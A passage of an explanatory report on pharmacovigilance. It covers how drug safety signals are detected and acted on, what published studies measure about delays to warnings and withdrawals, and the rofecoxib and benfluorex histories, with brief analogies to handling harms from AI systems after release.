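# How long it takes to act on warning signs of harm: the record of drug safety and its lessons for AI

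## How a drug safety warning becomes a regulatory decision

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they reach the market. Many countries set up agencies for it after the thalidomide disaster of 1961 (Rawson, 2016, *Drug safety*). Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now monitors medicines in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the member states' national agencies do so in the European Union.

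If drug regulators wait for good evidence of harm, more people take the drug in the meantime, but if they act on poor evidence, they may take a useful drug away from patients who need it. Developers and regulators of AI systems now face a similar choice when reports of harm come in after release. Drug regulators have faced it for decades, and we can use the dates in their records to measure how long they took to act.

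### What approval trials miss

Companies test a drug on relatively few people before approval. For drugs taken for six months or more to treat conditions that are not life-threatening, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug in trials, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The FDA acknowledges in the same guidance that even large trial programmes cannot reveal every risk.

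Trials can miss a rare side effect, and the rule of three estimates how common a missed one could be. If a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that none of n trial patients gets it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A company that sees no liver failure among 3,000 patients can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million people taking the drug would have about a thousand cases.

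The rule can also be used to calculate how many patients are needed to detect a reaction. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, uses it to show that a company would need 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction. One case is rarely persuasive, and by the same calculation three cases would take about 6,300 patients. The figure 3/n is an upper limit on the reaction's frequency, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators have companies use this figure to assign a frequency to some reactions first seen after approval, which can make those reactions look more common than they are.

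Most new drugs are approved after fewer than 3,000 patients have taken them. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before EU approval between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appeared in trials of those sizes could still have a rate as high as about 1 in 600 for the typical ordinary medicine and 1 in 110 for the typical orphan one. These figures are slightly optimistic, because the counts include healthy volunteers and anyone who took even a single dose. The median across all new medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

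The rule assumes that the harm occurs only in people taking the drug, but many harms also occur without it. If a drug doubles the risk of a heart problem that affects 1 in 1,000 similar people anyway (the background rate), it adds the same 1 case per 1,000 patients as before, but the company now has to distinguish drug cases from ordinary ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, it would need roughly 23,500 patients on the drug and as many off it.

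A one-year trial also cannot detect harms that first appear in year three. If only 100 people take a drug for a full year, a reaction that first appears in the twelfth month could affect 3% of patients and still not show up in the trial. Bouwman and colleagues confirmed that 83 of 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use met the international recommendation on six-month exposure. The public assessment reports gave no six-month figure for another 57, so the true share may be much higher.

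### From a suspicion to a signal

Suppose a patient develops liver failure four months after starting a new arthritis drug. This is an adverse event, meaning a harmful medical event after taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It becomes a suspected adverse drug reaction when someone suspects the drug, which may never happen because liver failure has many other causes. If the patient's doctor suspects the drug, she can send a spontaneous report to the manufacturer or the national agency. The report is called "spontaneous" because she noticed the case herself and no study was looking for it.

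In the EU, a company or agency that receives such a report has 15 days to send a serious case to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, and 90 days to send a non-serious one. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts those days from the date the information arrives, so the deadlines don't limit how long the doctor takes to report. US rules also give companies 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious reaction that the drug's label does not mention.

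The next step is signal detection, in which staff at EMA and the national agencies review computer-generated summaries of the reports, monthly for some substances and every three or six months for others. One method they use is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. They also keep a list of conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. According to EMA's *Signal management*, they give reports of these conditions special attention regardless of the statistics.

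A safety signal is information suggesting a possible new link between a product and a harm. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) sets the threshold at a link "judged to be of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action", or likely enough to investigate. Evidence that a known reaction is more frequent or more severe than previously thought also counts. A signal does not mean that the medicine caused the harm, because the patient's illness or another drug may have done so.

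Whoever spots a signal then has to validate it by checking that there is enough evidence to justify further analysis. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) lists what to look at, including whether the label already mentions the reaction, how many cases remain once duplicates are removed, and whether the reaction faded when patients stopped the drug and returned when they started again. A signal that fails this check is "non-validated", which means only that the evidence was too thin at the time, so the signal can be raised again later.

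### Assessment and action

In the EU, a validated signal goes to a rapporteur (the committee member responsible for that medicine) or to a lead member state, who has 30 days to decide whether EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), should take it up. If PRAC wants more data, the company usually has two months to supply them and the committee has 60 days to assess them. The standard route from validated signal to recommendation therefore takes about five months, or longer if the committee asks further questions. Urgent problems have a faster route, in which a company that identifies a safety issue likely to need prompt action must tell the authorities within three working days.

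No comparable deadline applies to the time between the first report and a validated signal. EMA's 2017 guideline recommends checking the database at least every six months, but when there are few reports, staff can check many times without finding enough evidence to validate a signal.

*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) compared 101 PRAC signals that led to a change in product information with 71 that the committee closed without action. The odds of a change were about eight times higher when at least three kinds of evidence supported the signal, such as case reports, clinical trials and animal studies. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 40, because only 20 signals had that much support. A plausible biological mechanism, a serious event and a drug no more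 than five years old were each associated with odds about four times higher. Disproportionate reporting did not predict a change. However, 43% of the signals that led to a change rested on spontaneous reports alone, so the committee does not always wait for better data. The comparison excludes signals that moved into other procedures or led to stronger measures, so we can learn little from it about how regulators reach the most drastic decisions.

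PRAC can only recommend action. For a medicine with a single EU-wide authorisation, the European Commission makes the binding decision, on the advice of EMA's main committee for human medicines. For a medicine with national authorisations, the national agencies decide, sometimes after an EU-wide review called a referral. The FDA assesses the evidence and makes most decisions itself. The table lists the main actions, from mildest to most severe.

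| Action | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the label | The maker of a brand-name drug may add a warning before the FDA approves the wording; the FDA can also order a change | The company applies, often after a PRAC recommendation; the Commission or national agency approves |
| Warning letter to doctors | The company, often at the FDA's request | The company, in agreement with the authorities |
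| New safety study | The FDA can require one | The Commission or national agency can require one |
| Restriction on who may prescribe or receive the drug | The FDA, through a mandatory risk management programme | The Commission or national agency; in urgent cases the company may also act first |
| Suspension | For most drugs, only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, on finding an imminent hazard to the public | The Commission or national agency; in an emergency a member state may suspend use on its own territory |
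| Permanent withdrawal | The company, by choice; or the FDA, after offering the company a hearing | The company, by choice; or the Commission or national agency, by revoking the authorisation |

The European column describes the law as it applies in December 2026. A reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

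Regulators can choose different actions from this table for the same drug. European agencies took the diabetes drug rosiglitazone off the market, while the United States, Canada and Australia kept it on sale under tight restrictions. Rawson points out that these decisions depend partly on what other treatments patients have and on how each agency approaches risk.

### How much gets through: the EU in 2025

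EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports of suspected reactions to marketed medicines in 2025. Many were follow-ups, and together they covered about 1.13 million individual patients' cases. In the same year EMA's own staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, of which 68% came from screening the database and 27% from the scientific literature. They closed 894 without validating them, kept monitoring 99 and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. The remaining 33, just under 3%, reached PRAC.

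PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals in all, including 27 from the member states. The count of 1,201 excludes those 27 because it covers only substances in medicines with an EU-wide authorisation. The figures of 1.77 million, 1,201 and 60 are therefore not successive stages of a single process.

Of the 60 signals, 26 led to a change in product information and 12 led to nothing beyond routine monitoring. One, about elderly people who needed hospital care after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral. The other 21 were still being assessed at the end of the year. The changes in product information covered side effects ranging from eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to blood cancers with the antipsychotic clozapine. The usual result is a new line or paragraph in a leaflet. Withdrawal is rare, and none of the 60 signals had led to one by December.

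Some of the 894 closed signals may be real reactions for which there is not yet enough evidence, so it would be wrong to count them all as false alarms, meaning signals that lead to investigation or action although the product did not cause the harm. EMA's annual figures do not show how many are real. They also do not show how long any of the harms went unnoticed, because they give outcomes without dates for each signal.

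### Three delays

The time from harm to regulatory action can be divided into three delays. The reporting delay runs from the harm to the first report of it. The assessment delay runs from the first report to the recognition of a safety signal, which in EU terms means validation. The response delay runs from the recognised signal to action, such as a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal. PRAC's formal assessment happens after validation, so it counts towards the response delay rather than the assessment delay.

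Suppose the arthritis drug went on sale in January 2010. The first patient developed liver failure in March 2011, and her doctor reported it in September 2011. The regulator validated a signal in September 2014, added a warning to the label in June 2015 and withdrew the drug in March 2018. The reporting delay was six months, and the assessment delay was three years. The response delay was nine months if the warning counts as a response, or three and a half years if only the withdrawal counts.

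| Clock starts at | Time to the warning | Time to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, January 2010 | 5 years 5 months | 8 years 2 months |
| First harm, March 2011 | 4 years 3 months | 7 years |
| First report, September 2011 | 3 years 9 months | 6 years 6 months |
| Recognised signal, September 2014 | 9 months | 3 years 6 months |

The lag for this one invented drug therefore ranges from nine months to more than eight years, and every figure is correct. A critic of the regulator will probably quote the longer lags more often. The starting point can also change later. If a historian finds a letter about the same patient in a small medical journal from April 2011, the lag from first report grows by five months, although the regulator did nothing differently.

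Rawson sees no reason why the time from launch to first report should correlate with the time from first report to withdrawal. A reaction may go unreported for years and the drug then be withdrawn within days, or an early first report may not justify a quick withdrawal. A study that finds faster withdrawals therefore has to show which interval got shorter.

The delays can be calculated in the same way for an AI system in public use. A chatbot harms someone on a particular day, and later someone reports it to the developer, a regulator or a public database of AI incidents. The developer eventually recognises a pattern, then warns users, restricts a feature or rolls the system back to an earlier version. Like drug trials, tests before release can miss rare harms. Even if the tests resemble real use, 3,000 test conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about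 1 in 1,000, and a popular chatbot has a thousand conversations very quickly.

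## How long regulators took: measurements across many drugs

Researchers have measured how long regulators took to respond to hundreds of withdrawn drugs and thousands of safety signals. The median times range from about one year to about ten, largely because the studies used different start and end points and covered different drugs.

### From the first report to withdrawal

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) made the largest count of drug withdrawals, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched World Health Organization (WHO) lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and journals for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn in any country because of adverse reactions. They found 644 and excluded 182, mostly herbal and over-the-counter products and drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. For each of the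 other 462, they looked up the year it was launched, the year the reaction that led to its withdrawal was first reported, and the year it was first withdrawn anywhere.

The median time from first report to first withdrawal was 6 years. About a quarter of the products were gone within a year, and about a quarter took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was 3 years. The first report itself came a median of 8 years after launch, or 4 years for drugs launched after 1960. From launch to first withdrawal the medians were 18 and 10 years. (The 8 and the 6 do not add up to 18 because the drug in the middle of one ranking is rarely in the middle of another.)

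The 6 years cover both the assessment delay and the response delay. Onakpoya and colleagues had no dates for the harms, so they could not measure the reporting delay. They think this delay probably didn't affect their results much, but that is hard to check because doctors never report many of the reactions they see.

They also plotted the time from launch to first report against the time from first report to withdrawal, and found that drugs with early reports did not leave the market any faster after those reports. The plot is a weak test because the data include no withdrawals after 2013. A drug launched in 1980 and first reported in 2010 could have at most three years between report and withdrawal, while one first reported in 1981 could have 32. A long first interval therefore leaves time only for a short second one, which could hide a real link between early reports and early action.

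*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs for which deaths were a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, and another 12 did so in the second year. For the other 38 (47%), the first withdrawal took more than two years. The median delay was therefore between one and two years.

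Twelve of the 95 drugs caused deaths through overdose. The average time from first reported death to withdrawal was 13 years for these drugs, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed people at normal doses. The longest interval was 56 years, for phenobarbital. A doctor described a fatal poisoning in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. Doctors knew that an overdose could kill and still had good reason to prescribe the drug for epilepsy, so it would be odd to call this interval a failure to act.

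The same group also studied the 40 products, out of 353 withdrawn products launched since 1950, that left the market in every country. The median time from first report to first withdrawal was 1 year, with a range of 0 to 43 years, and worldwide withdrawal followed within a year of the first withdrawal. Deaths had occurred with 27 of the 40 products, and the manufacturer started the first withdrawal in 28 cases. These were probably the clearest cases, with little for companies and regulators to dispute, so the 1-year median is a poor guide to how long it takes to act on a disputed harm.

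Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, started with all 528 new active substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had been withdrawn. Lexchin had exact dates for most of the approvals and withdrawals. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 1,271 days, or about three and a half years. Four of the 22 are doubtful cases: two drugs failed to show a benefit, one had problems with the conduct of its trials, and one never went on sale in Canada. Leaving out those four does not change the median.

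Eleven of the 22 drugs carried a serious safety warning before they were withdrawn. For these, the median time from warning to withdrawal was 329 days. The times ranged from 23 days for the cholesterol drug cerivastatin to 3,117 days, or eight and a half years, for the obesity drug sibutramine. The other eleven had no such warning, so withdrawal was the first serious step Canadian doctors heard about from the regulator.

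### From the first report to a recognised signal

Most safety problems do not end in withdrawal. In *A Comparison of Signals of Designated Medical Events and Non‑designated Medical Events*, Sartori, Aronson and colleagues (2024) measured how long it took for anyone to communicate a signal. They collected 4,520 signals that regulators, researchers and other organisations had put in writing between 1986 and 2020, for example in committee minutes. For each one, they looked up the first report of the same reaction to the same drug in VigiBase, the WHO's global database of suspected reactions.

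The median time from first report to communication was about 10 years (the abstract gives 10 and the results section 9). This is close to what we call the assessment delay. One report is seldom enough to justify an investigation, so Sartori and colleagues also measured from later starting points. The median was 7 years from the year VigiBase held three reports, and 6 years from the year the reaction first made up a disproportionate share of the drug's reports.

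These last two figures may make regulators look worse than they deserve, because they come from a 2020 copy of a database that pools reports from many countries. An official in one national agency in 1995 may have had only a few of those reports. Disproportionate reporting is also weak evidence, as the PRAC signals showed.

The 10-year figure is also somewhat too high, because it excludes 583 signals that had no report in VigiBase before the year of communication. Some of these may have come from trials, before any doctor had sent in a report. Counting all 583 as delays of zero would probably lower the median by a year or two.

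#### Priority events

EMA has a list of 62 terms for serious conditions that get special attention. Sartori and colleagues compared 919 signals about listed conditions with 3,601 about other reactions and found the same median delay, although we would expect the listed conditions to have shorter delays. In a random pair with one signal from each group, the chance that the listed condition had the shorter delay is 51% (confidence interval 49% to 53%). But signals about listed conditions rested on slightly fewer reports, with a median of 15 against 20.

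Sartori and colleagues suggest that the list may not be having its intended effect, but their comparison is not a good test of that. They applied the 2020 version of the list to signals going back to 1986, nine years before EMA opened, and to signals from organisations that didn't have to use it. Testing whether the list makes EMA faster would require comparing EMA's own signals from before and after the list was introduced.

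#### Complete reports

Sartori and colleagues scored each report's completeness from 0 to 1, reducing the score by a set proportion for each missing item, such as the patient's age, the dose or the time between taking the drug and falling ill. When the scores of the reports behind a signal averaged more than 0.8, the median time to communication was 2 years for listed conditions and 3 years for other reactions. When they averaged 0.46 or less, the median was 10 years for both.

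Better reports may well save some time, because assessors need these details to judge whether the drug was responsible, but they may not account for the whole difference of seven or eight years. A short delay can also produce a high completeness score. A signal communicated after two years usually rests on a handful of reports, and if these come from a few careful doctors, they can easily average more than 0.8. After ten years, many sparser reports have lowered the average. The data fit this explanation too, since the signals with complete reports rested on far fewer reports. An experiment in which some reporters get help filling in the form would distinguish between the two explanations.

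The University of Oxford has since released *Time to communication and years of first report of signals* (2026), a dataset that lists these years for each signal. Other researchers can use it to check the medians, but it covers the same signals, so it adds none communicated after 2020.

Communicating a signal does not by itself protect patients. In 2026 Sartori and colleagues examined 627 signals and found that few came with complete instructions for preventing the harm.

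### What happened to recognised signals

Since a reform of US drug law in 2007, the FDA has published a quarterly list of potential signals from its reporting database. Each entry stays on the FDA's website until the agency has finished its evaluation and either the agency or the company has acted. Researchers can therefore follow signals from the date of listing instead of choosing them by how they turned out.

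*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed the 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them, including 93% of those at least three years old. Of the resolved signals, 322 (78%) led to regulatory action, with 319 leading to a label change, 59 to a public communication, and some to both. These shares do not show how long a typical signal took, because a signal listed in 2008 counts as resolved whether the FDA resolved it in 2009 or in 2019.

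The researchers also checked whether published studies supported the FDA's decisions on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of these, and 57 of the 76 had relevant published research. At least one study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of the 57. Sentinel, the FDA's system for active surveillance of health data, had published relevant assessments for four signals, and none of the assessments supported the FDA's action. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on less evidence than it should have. Either way, it was often willing to change a label without a published study confirming the harm, so a lack of such studies cannot fully explain long delays.

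The European comparison by Insani and colleagues covers outcomes rather than delays, but it also gives the age of each drug. Of the 101 signals that led to a change in product information, 54 concerned drugs on the market for more than 15 years. This fits Sartori and colleagues' finding that the median signal came 14 or 15 years after launch. New warnings can still emerge for old drugs because evidence builds up slowly, or because doctors begin to use the drugs in different patients.

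Insani and colleagues also found signs that the committee asks for different evidence depending on what it adds to the product information. Signals about serious events were more likely to lead to a new warning for doctors. Signals in which the reaction had returned when a patient restarted the drug were more likely to lead to a new entry in the list of side effects. The committee may therefore need less proof to warn about a reaction than to state that the drug causes it, which would let it warn doctors sooner. Only 13 signals led to a warning alone, so this is tentative.

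### Why the medians run from one year to ten

| Source | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onakpoya and colleagues | 462 withdrawn products | First report of the reaction | First withdrawal in any country | 6 years |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | Those launched after 1960 | First report of the reaction | First withdrawal in any country | 3 years |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | 81 drugs withdrawn over deaths, launched after 1950 | First reported death | First withdrawal in any country | Between 1 and 2 years |
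| The same group | 40 products withdrawn worldwide | First report of the reaction | First withdrawal in any country | 1 year |
| Lexchin | 22 drugs withdrawn in Canada | Canadian approval | Canadian withdrawal | 3.5 years |
| Lexchin | The 11 with an earlier warning | First serious warning | Canadian withdrawal | 0.9 years |
| Sartori and colleagues | 3,937 signals | First report in VigiBase | First written communication | 9 or 10 years |
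| Sartori and colleagues | 3,639 signals | Third report in VigiBase | First written communication | 7 years |
| Sartori and colleagues | 2,448 signals | Disproportionate reporting in VigiBase | First written communication | 6 years |

Someone has to recognise a signal before a regulator can withdraw the drug, yet in the table recognition took about 10 years and withdrawal took 6 or fewer, mainly because the two figures cover different harms. Companies and regulators withdraw drugs over liver failure, heart damage and deaths, while the 4,520 signals include many less urgent reactions that at most add a line to a leaflet.

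The first report also means something different in each study. Onakpoya and colleagues searched the medical literature, where the first report is usually a doctor's published account of a case. VigiBase holds millions of reports, and with a widely used drug someone will sooner or later report almost any common illness. Some patients on a blood pressure drug will get headaches whether or not the drug causes them, so the first headache report will arrive soon after launch and won't show that the drug is responsible. If the drug is later found to cause headaches, the delay will still be counted from that report.

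Measuring the delay only up to the first withdrawal in any country makes it look shorter than it was for most patients. Of the 462 products, only 43 left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in just one country. If Norway withdrew a drug after two years, the delay would count as two years even if the drug stayed on sale in thirty other countries.

Most of the studies also calculate delays by subtracting one calendar year from another, so a delay recorded as one year could have lasted anywhere from a few days to almost two years. If a doctor reported a reaction on 30 December 2003 and the company withdrew the drug on 2 January 2004, the delay counts as one year. It would also count as one year if the report came in January 2003 and the withdrawal in December 2004. This hardly matters for a median of 10 years, but it makes a median of one year very imprecise.

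### Whether the delay has become shorter

Onakpoya and colleagues concluded that the time from first report to withdrawal had not consistently improved over 60 years. Rawson disagreed after dividing the same 462 products by launch date. For drugs launched before 1961, the median time from first report to withdrawal was 16 years. It fell to 5 years for launches from 1961 to 1975, 2 years for 1976 to 1990 and 1 year for 1991 to 2013. Rawson also argued that the oldest products are weak evidence about modern regulators, since 64 of the 462 went on sale before the Second World War. Onakpoya and colleagues themselves noted that, from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half across the whole sample.

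Much of the fall in Rawson's medians could come from the study's design. A drug launched in 2008 can appear in a list that ends in 2013 only if it failed within five years. Drugs launched that year that took longer to fail would appear only in a later list.

The Canadian data show how large this effect can be. Canada approved five of Lexchin's 22 drugs between 1990 and 1994. One lasted 231 days, and the other four lasted between 9 and 21 years. Suppose Canada had approved five drugs with identical histories after the start of 2005. By October 2013, only the 231-day drug would have appeared in the data, and the group's median would have been less than eight months instead of nearly ten years, even though nobody had acted faster.

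We can partly correct for this with Rawson's figures. Every drug launched between 1976 and 1990 had at least 23 years in which to be withdrawn before the list ended, and the median time from launch to withdrawal was 6 years. For drugs launched between 1961 and 1975, the median was 17 years. About a quarter of these older drugs took more than 22 years, and if we drop them to make the groups comparable, the median is still at least 10 years. The time from launch to withdrawal therefore did become shorter for the drugs that were withdrawn.

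The same correction does not settle the dispute about the time from first report to withdrawal. The median fell from 5 years in the older group to 2 in the newer one, but without its slowest quarter, the older group's median could be as low as 1 year. Reanalyzing the 462 individual records with equal follow-up could show whether the improvement is real.

Sartori and colleagues found the opposite trend. Among signals communicated from 1986 to 2005, the median delay was 5 years for listed conditions and 4 years for other reactions. For 2006 to 2020, the medians were 9 and 10 years, respectively. They suggest that regulators now pick up signals about drugs that have been on sale for decades, and that some harms take years of use to appear. The age of the database also affects the figures. VigiBase contains reports from 1968 onwards, so a signal communicated in 1990 could have a measured delay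 of at most 22 years, while one communicated in 2015 could have a delay of up to 47.

So recent delays tend to look short when we sort cases by launch date and long when we sort them by decision date. Neither trend reliably shows how quickly regulators work unless the researcher gives every period the same follow-up.

The usual remedy is to include unresolved cases. In survival analysis, a signal that has been open for four years counts as a delay of at least four years. The FDA's quarterly lists would allow this because they include unresolved signals. Lists of withdrawn drugs do not, because they omit every drug that should have been withdrawn but never was. They also omit most drugs, since only about 2% to 4% of approved medicines are ever withdrawn for safety reasons.

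### How much of the delay was avoidable

In the study of drug deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that some of the deaths could have been avoided, and propose that agencies consider temporarily suspending a drug when someone reports a death. Some deaths were very likely avoidable, but we cannot work out how many from the intervals, because the researchers found each first report by working backwards from a withdrawal.

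Working backwards from a drug's withdrawal makes the first report of harm look much more informative than it was. Onakpoya and colleagues measured the delay from the earliest mention of the reaction they could find. That report turned out to matter for every drug on their list, but at the time the agency also had many others that led nowhere or that nobody followed up. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a survey of 63 suspected reactions that doctors described in five medical journals in 1997. Researchers had not investigated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported the link for only three. An agency that suspended a drug after every such report would suspend many useful drugs too, but a list of withdrawn drugs includes only the cases where suspension would have been right.

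The median interval doesn't distinguish between causes of delay, even among drugs that deserved withdrawal. One drug might take six years because nobody saw a second case for four years, a study took another year, and the agency then spent a year arguing with the company. Another might take six years because the agency ignored a strong signal. The first agency needed better reporting or faster studies, while the second needed to act on the evidence it already had.

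The interval to withdrawal can also include years after the regulator first responded. Half of the Canadian drugs carried a serious warning before they were withdrawn, and Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on such earlier steps. Much of the remaining delay may have done little harm if the warning led doctors to stop prescribing the drug to the patients most at risk, but if doctors ignored it, patients faced the same danger until the drug was withdrawn.

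The number of people a drug harms depends on how many take it as well as how long it stays on the market. In 2003, the year before its withdrawal, the arthritis drug rofecoxib was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada. Leaving such a widely used drug on the market for one extra year can harm more people than leaving a rarely used one for ten. Lexchin found no public figures on how many people took each drug before its withdrawal, so the Canadian medians give every drug the same weight.

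In some cases it is not clear that the final decision was right. Doctors recorded the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with changes to the label. In the data this is a delay of 22 years, from 1952 to 1974. Someone who agrees with Sweden's 1995 decision would say that the drug should have stayed on sale with a warning, and would instead measure how long regulators took to add one.

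## Why known warnings were discounted: four drug histories

To explain a delay, we need to know what officials and companies knew at the time. Official inquiries into some drug disasters have published the memos and minutes that record this. Rofecoxib, benfluorex and valproate kept harming people for years after a company or regulator had seen a credible warning. Regulators acted on a warning about rosiglitazone, and the FDA later lifted its restrictions.

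### Rofecoxib

Merck designed the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, and the FDA approved it in 1999. To show that it was gentler, the company ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems. But 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). Those percentages amount to about 20 people on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.

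| Date | Evidence, and who had it | What they concluded | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Merck and the FDA had the VIGOR results | Merck: naproxen had protected the heart | Merck, by adding a warning or testing its explanation |
| September 2001 | The FDA had reviewed VIGOR | The FDA told Merck that its explanation was unproven | The FDA could stop misleading advertising or begin withdrawal proceedings, but could not order a new warning |
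| April 2002 | Merck and the FDA had VIGOR and further studies | They agreed on a label warning about heart attacks and strokes | Doctors, by choosing another painkiller |
| September 2004 | Merck had the results of APPROVe, a trial against placebo | Rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months | Merck, which withdrew the drug that month |

The naproxen explanation was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib had caused them. Merck could also point to other trials. In a 2001 paper in *Circulation*, company scientists and outside cardiologists pooled 23 of them and found no more heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on rofecoxib than on placebo. The relative risk on rofecoxib was 0.84, but the confidence interval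 ran from 0.51 to 1.38, so the analysis could not rule out an increase of as much as 38%.

Naproxen could have explained part of the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR, but the difference was so large that naproxen was unlikely to explain all of it. To do so, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents about a third in pooled trials. VIGOR recorded only about 24 heart attacks, so chance could have exaggerated the difference. But even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, patients on rofecoxib had about 1.7 times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, and naproxen would still have had to prevent about 40%.

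A trial comparing rofecoxib with placebo, with heart attacks as the main outcome, would have tested the explanation directly, but nobody completed one. The answer came four years and three months after the FDA received the VIGOR results, from APPROVe, a trial Merck had started to find out whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps.

FDA officials never treated the naproxen explanation as established. In a September 2001 warning letter, they told Merck that its advertising presented a hypothesis as fact, and that rofecoxib itself might promote clotting. The label stayed the same for another seven months. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency had no authority to dictate a label's wording and had to negotiate it with the company. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2007.

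### Benfluorex

The French company Servier sold benfluorex (Mediator) from 1976 for people with diabetes or high blood fats to take alongside a diet. It also sold two closely related appetite suppressants, the fenfluramines. The body turns all three drugs into the same active substance, norfenfluramine, and the recommended doses produce about the same concentration of it in the blood. *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), written for the French government's social affairs inspectorate, reconstructs what happened next.

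| Date | Evidence, and who had it | What they concluded | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Health officials had treated benfluorex as an appetite suppressant in a dispute over its name | They authorised it for diabetes and high blood fats | The health ministry |
| 1995 | The medicines agency had a large study linking appetite suppressants to pulmonary hypertension, a rare and deadly disease of the lung arteries | It restricted the fenfluramines but not benfluorex | The agency |
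| 1999 | The agency had one report of heart-valve disease and one of pulmonary hypertension | Its safety unit asked for a faster review; the inspectors found no reply | The agency |
| October 2003 | Spain's agency had reported a valve case to its European counterparts | Servier asked to withdraw the drug in Spain, and also in Italy | Servier and the French agency |
| 2007 | France's pharmacovigilance commission had growing evidence of harm and asked for a reassessment | The agency ended the use for blood fats but kept the use for diabetes | The agency |
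| July 2009 | The commission had further serious cases | It decided to wait for studies, one of them at least a year from completion | The commission, by advising withdrawal, and the agency |
| November 2009 | The agency had two studies showing valve damage, one of them Servier's own | It suspended the drug, and withdrew it for good in July 2010 | The agency |

Benfluorex escaped the 1995 restrictions because it was officially a drug for diabetes and blood fats. The agency's evaluation directorate extended the rules to "all appetite suppressants", but took this to mean drugs authorised as appetite suppressants. That same year, the health ministry banned pharmacists from using benfluorex in medicines they mixed themselves, because it was an appetite suppressant. It was the only substance on the ministry's list that was also on sale as an authorised medicine, and nobody at the directorate noticed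 this.

In February 1999 a report of damage to a patient's aortic valve reached the pharmacovigilance centre in Marseille. The agency's safety unit first drew attention to the case, then reclassified the link as "doubtful" without asking for the reporting doctor's detailed documents. The papers for the national commission's July meeting did not mention the case, and benfluorex came up only under other business. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn the drug that year. Two cases were stronger grounds for acting against benfluorex than they would have been against most drugs, because the agency already knew that the fenfluramines caused both diseases and that benfluorex produced the same substance in the body, and its own assessors had found little benefit.

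Bensadon and colleagues found that nobody had given the French committees a clear account of the Spanish withdrawal, which could have prompted a second look. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L’étrange confusion de l’ancien directeur de l’Afssaps*, France's Court of Auditors complained in 2006 that the agency had said nothing when benfluorex left the Spanish market, while French pharmacies went on selling it. The agency's director signed a reply stating that Mediator was no longer on sale, but French patients took it for three more years. When the agency narrowed the drug's authorised uses in 2007, it did not notify doctors, and the share of prescriptions for unauthorised uses rose from about 20% to about 70%.

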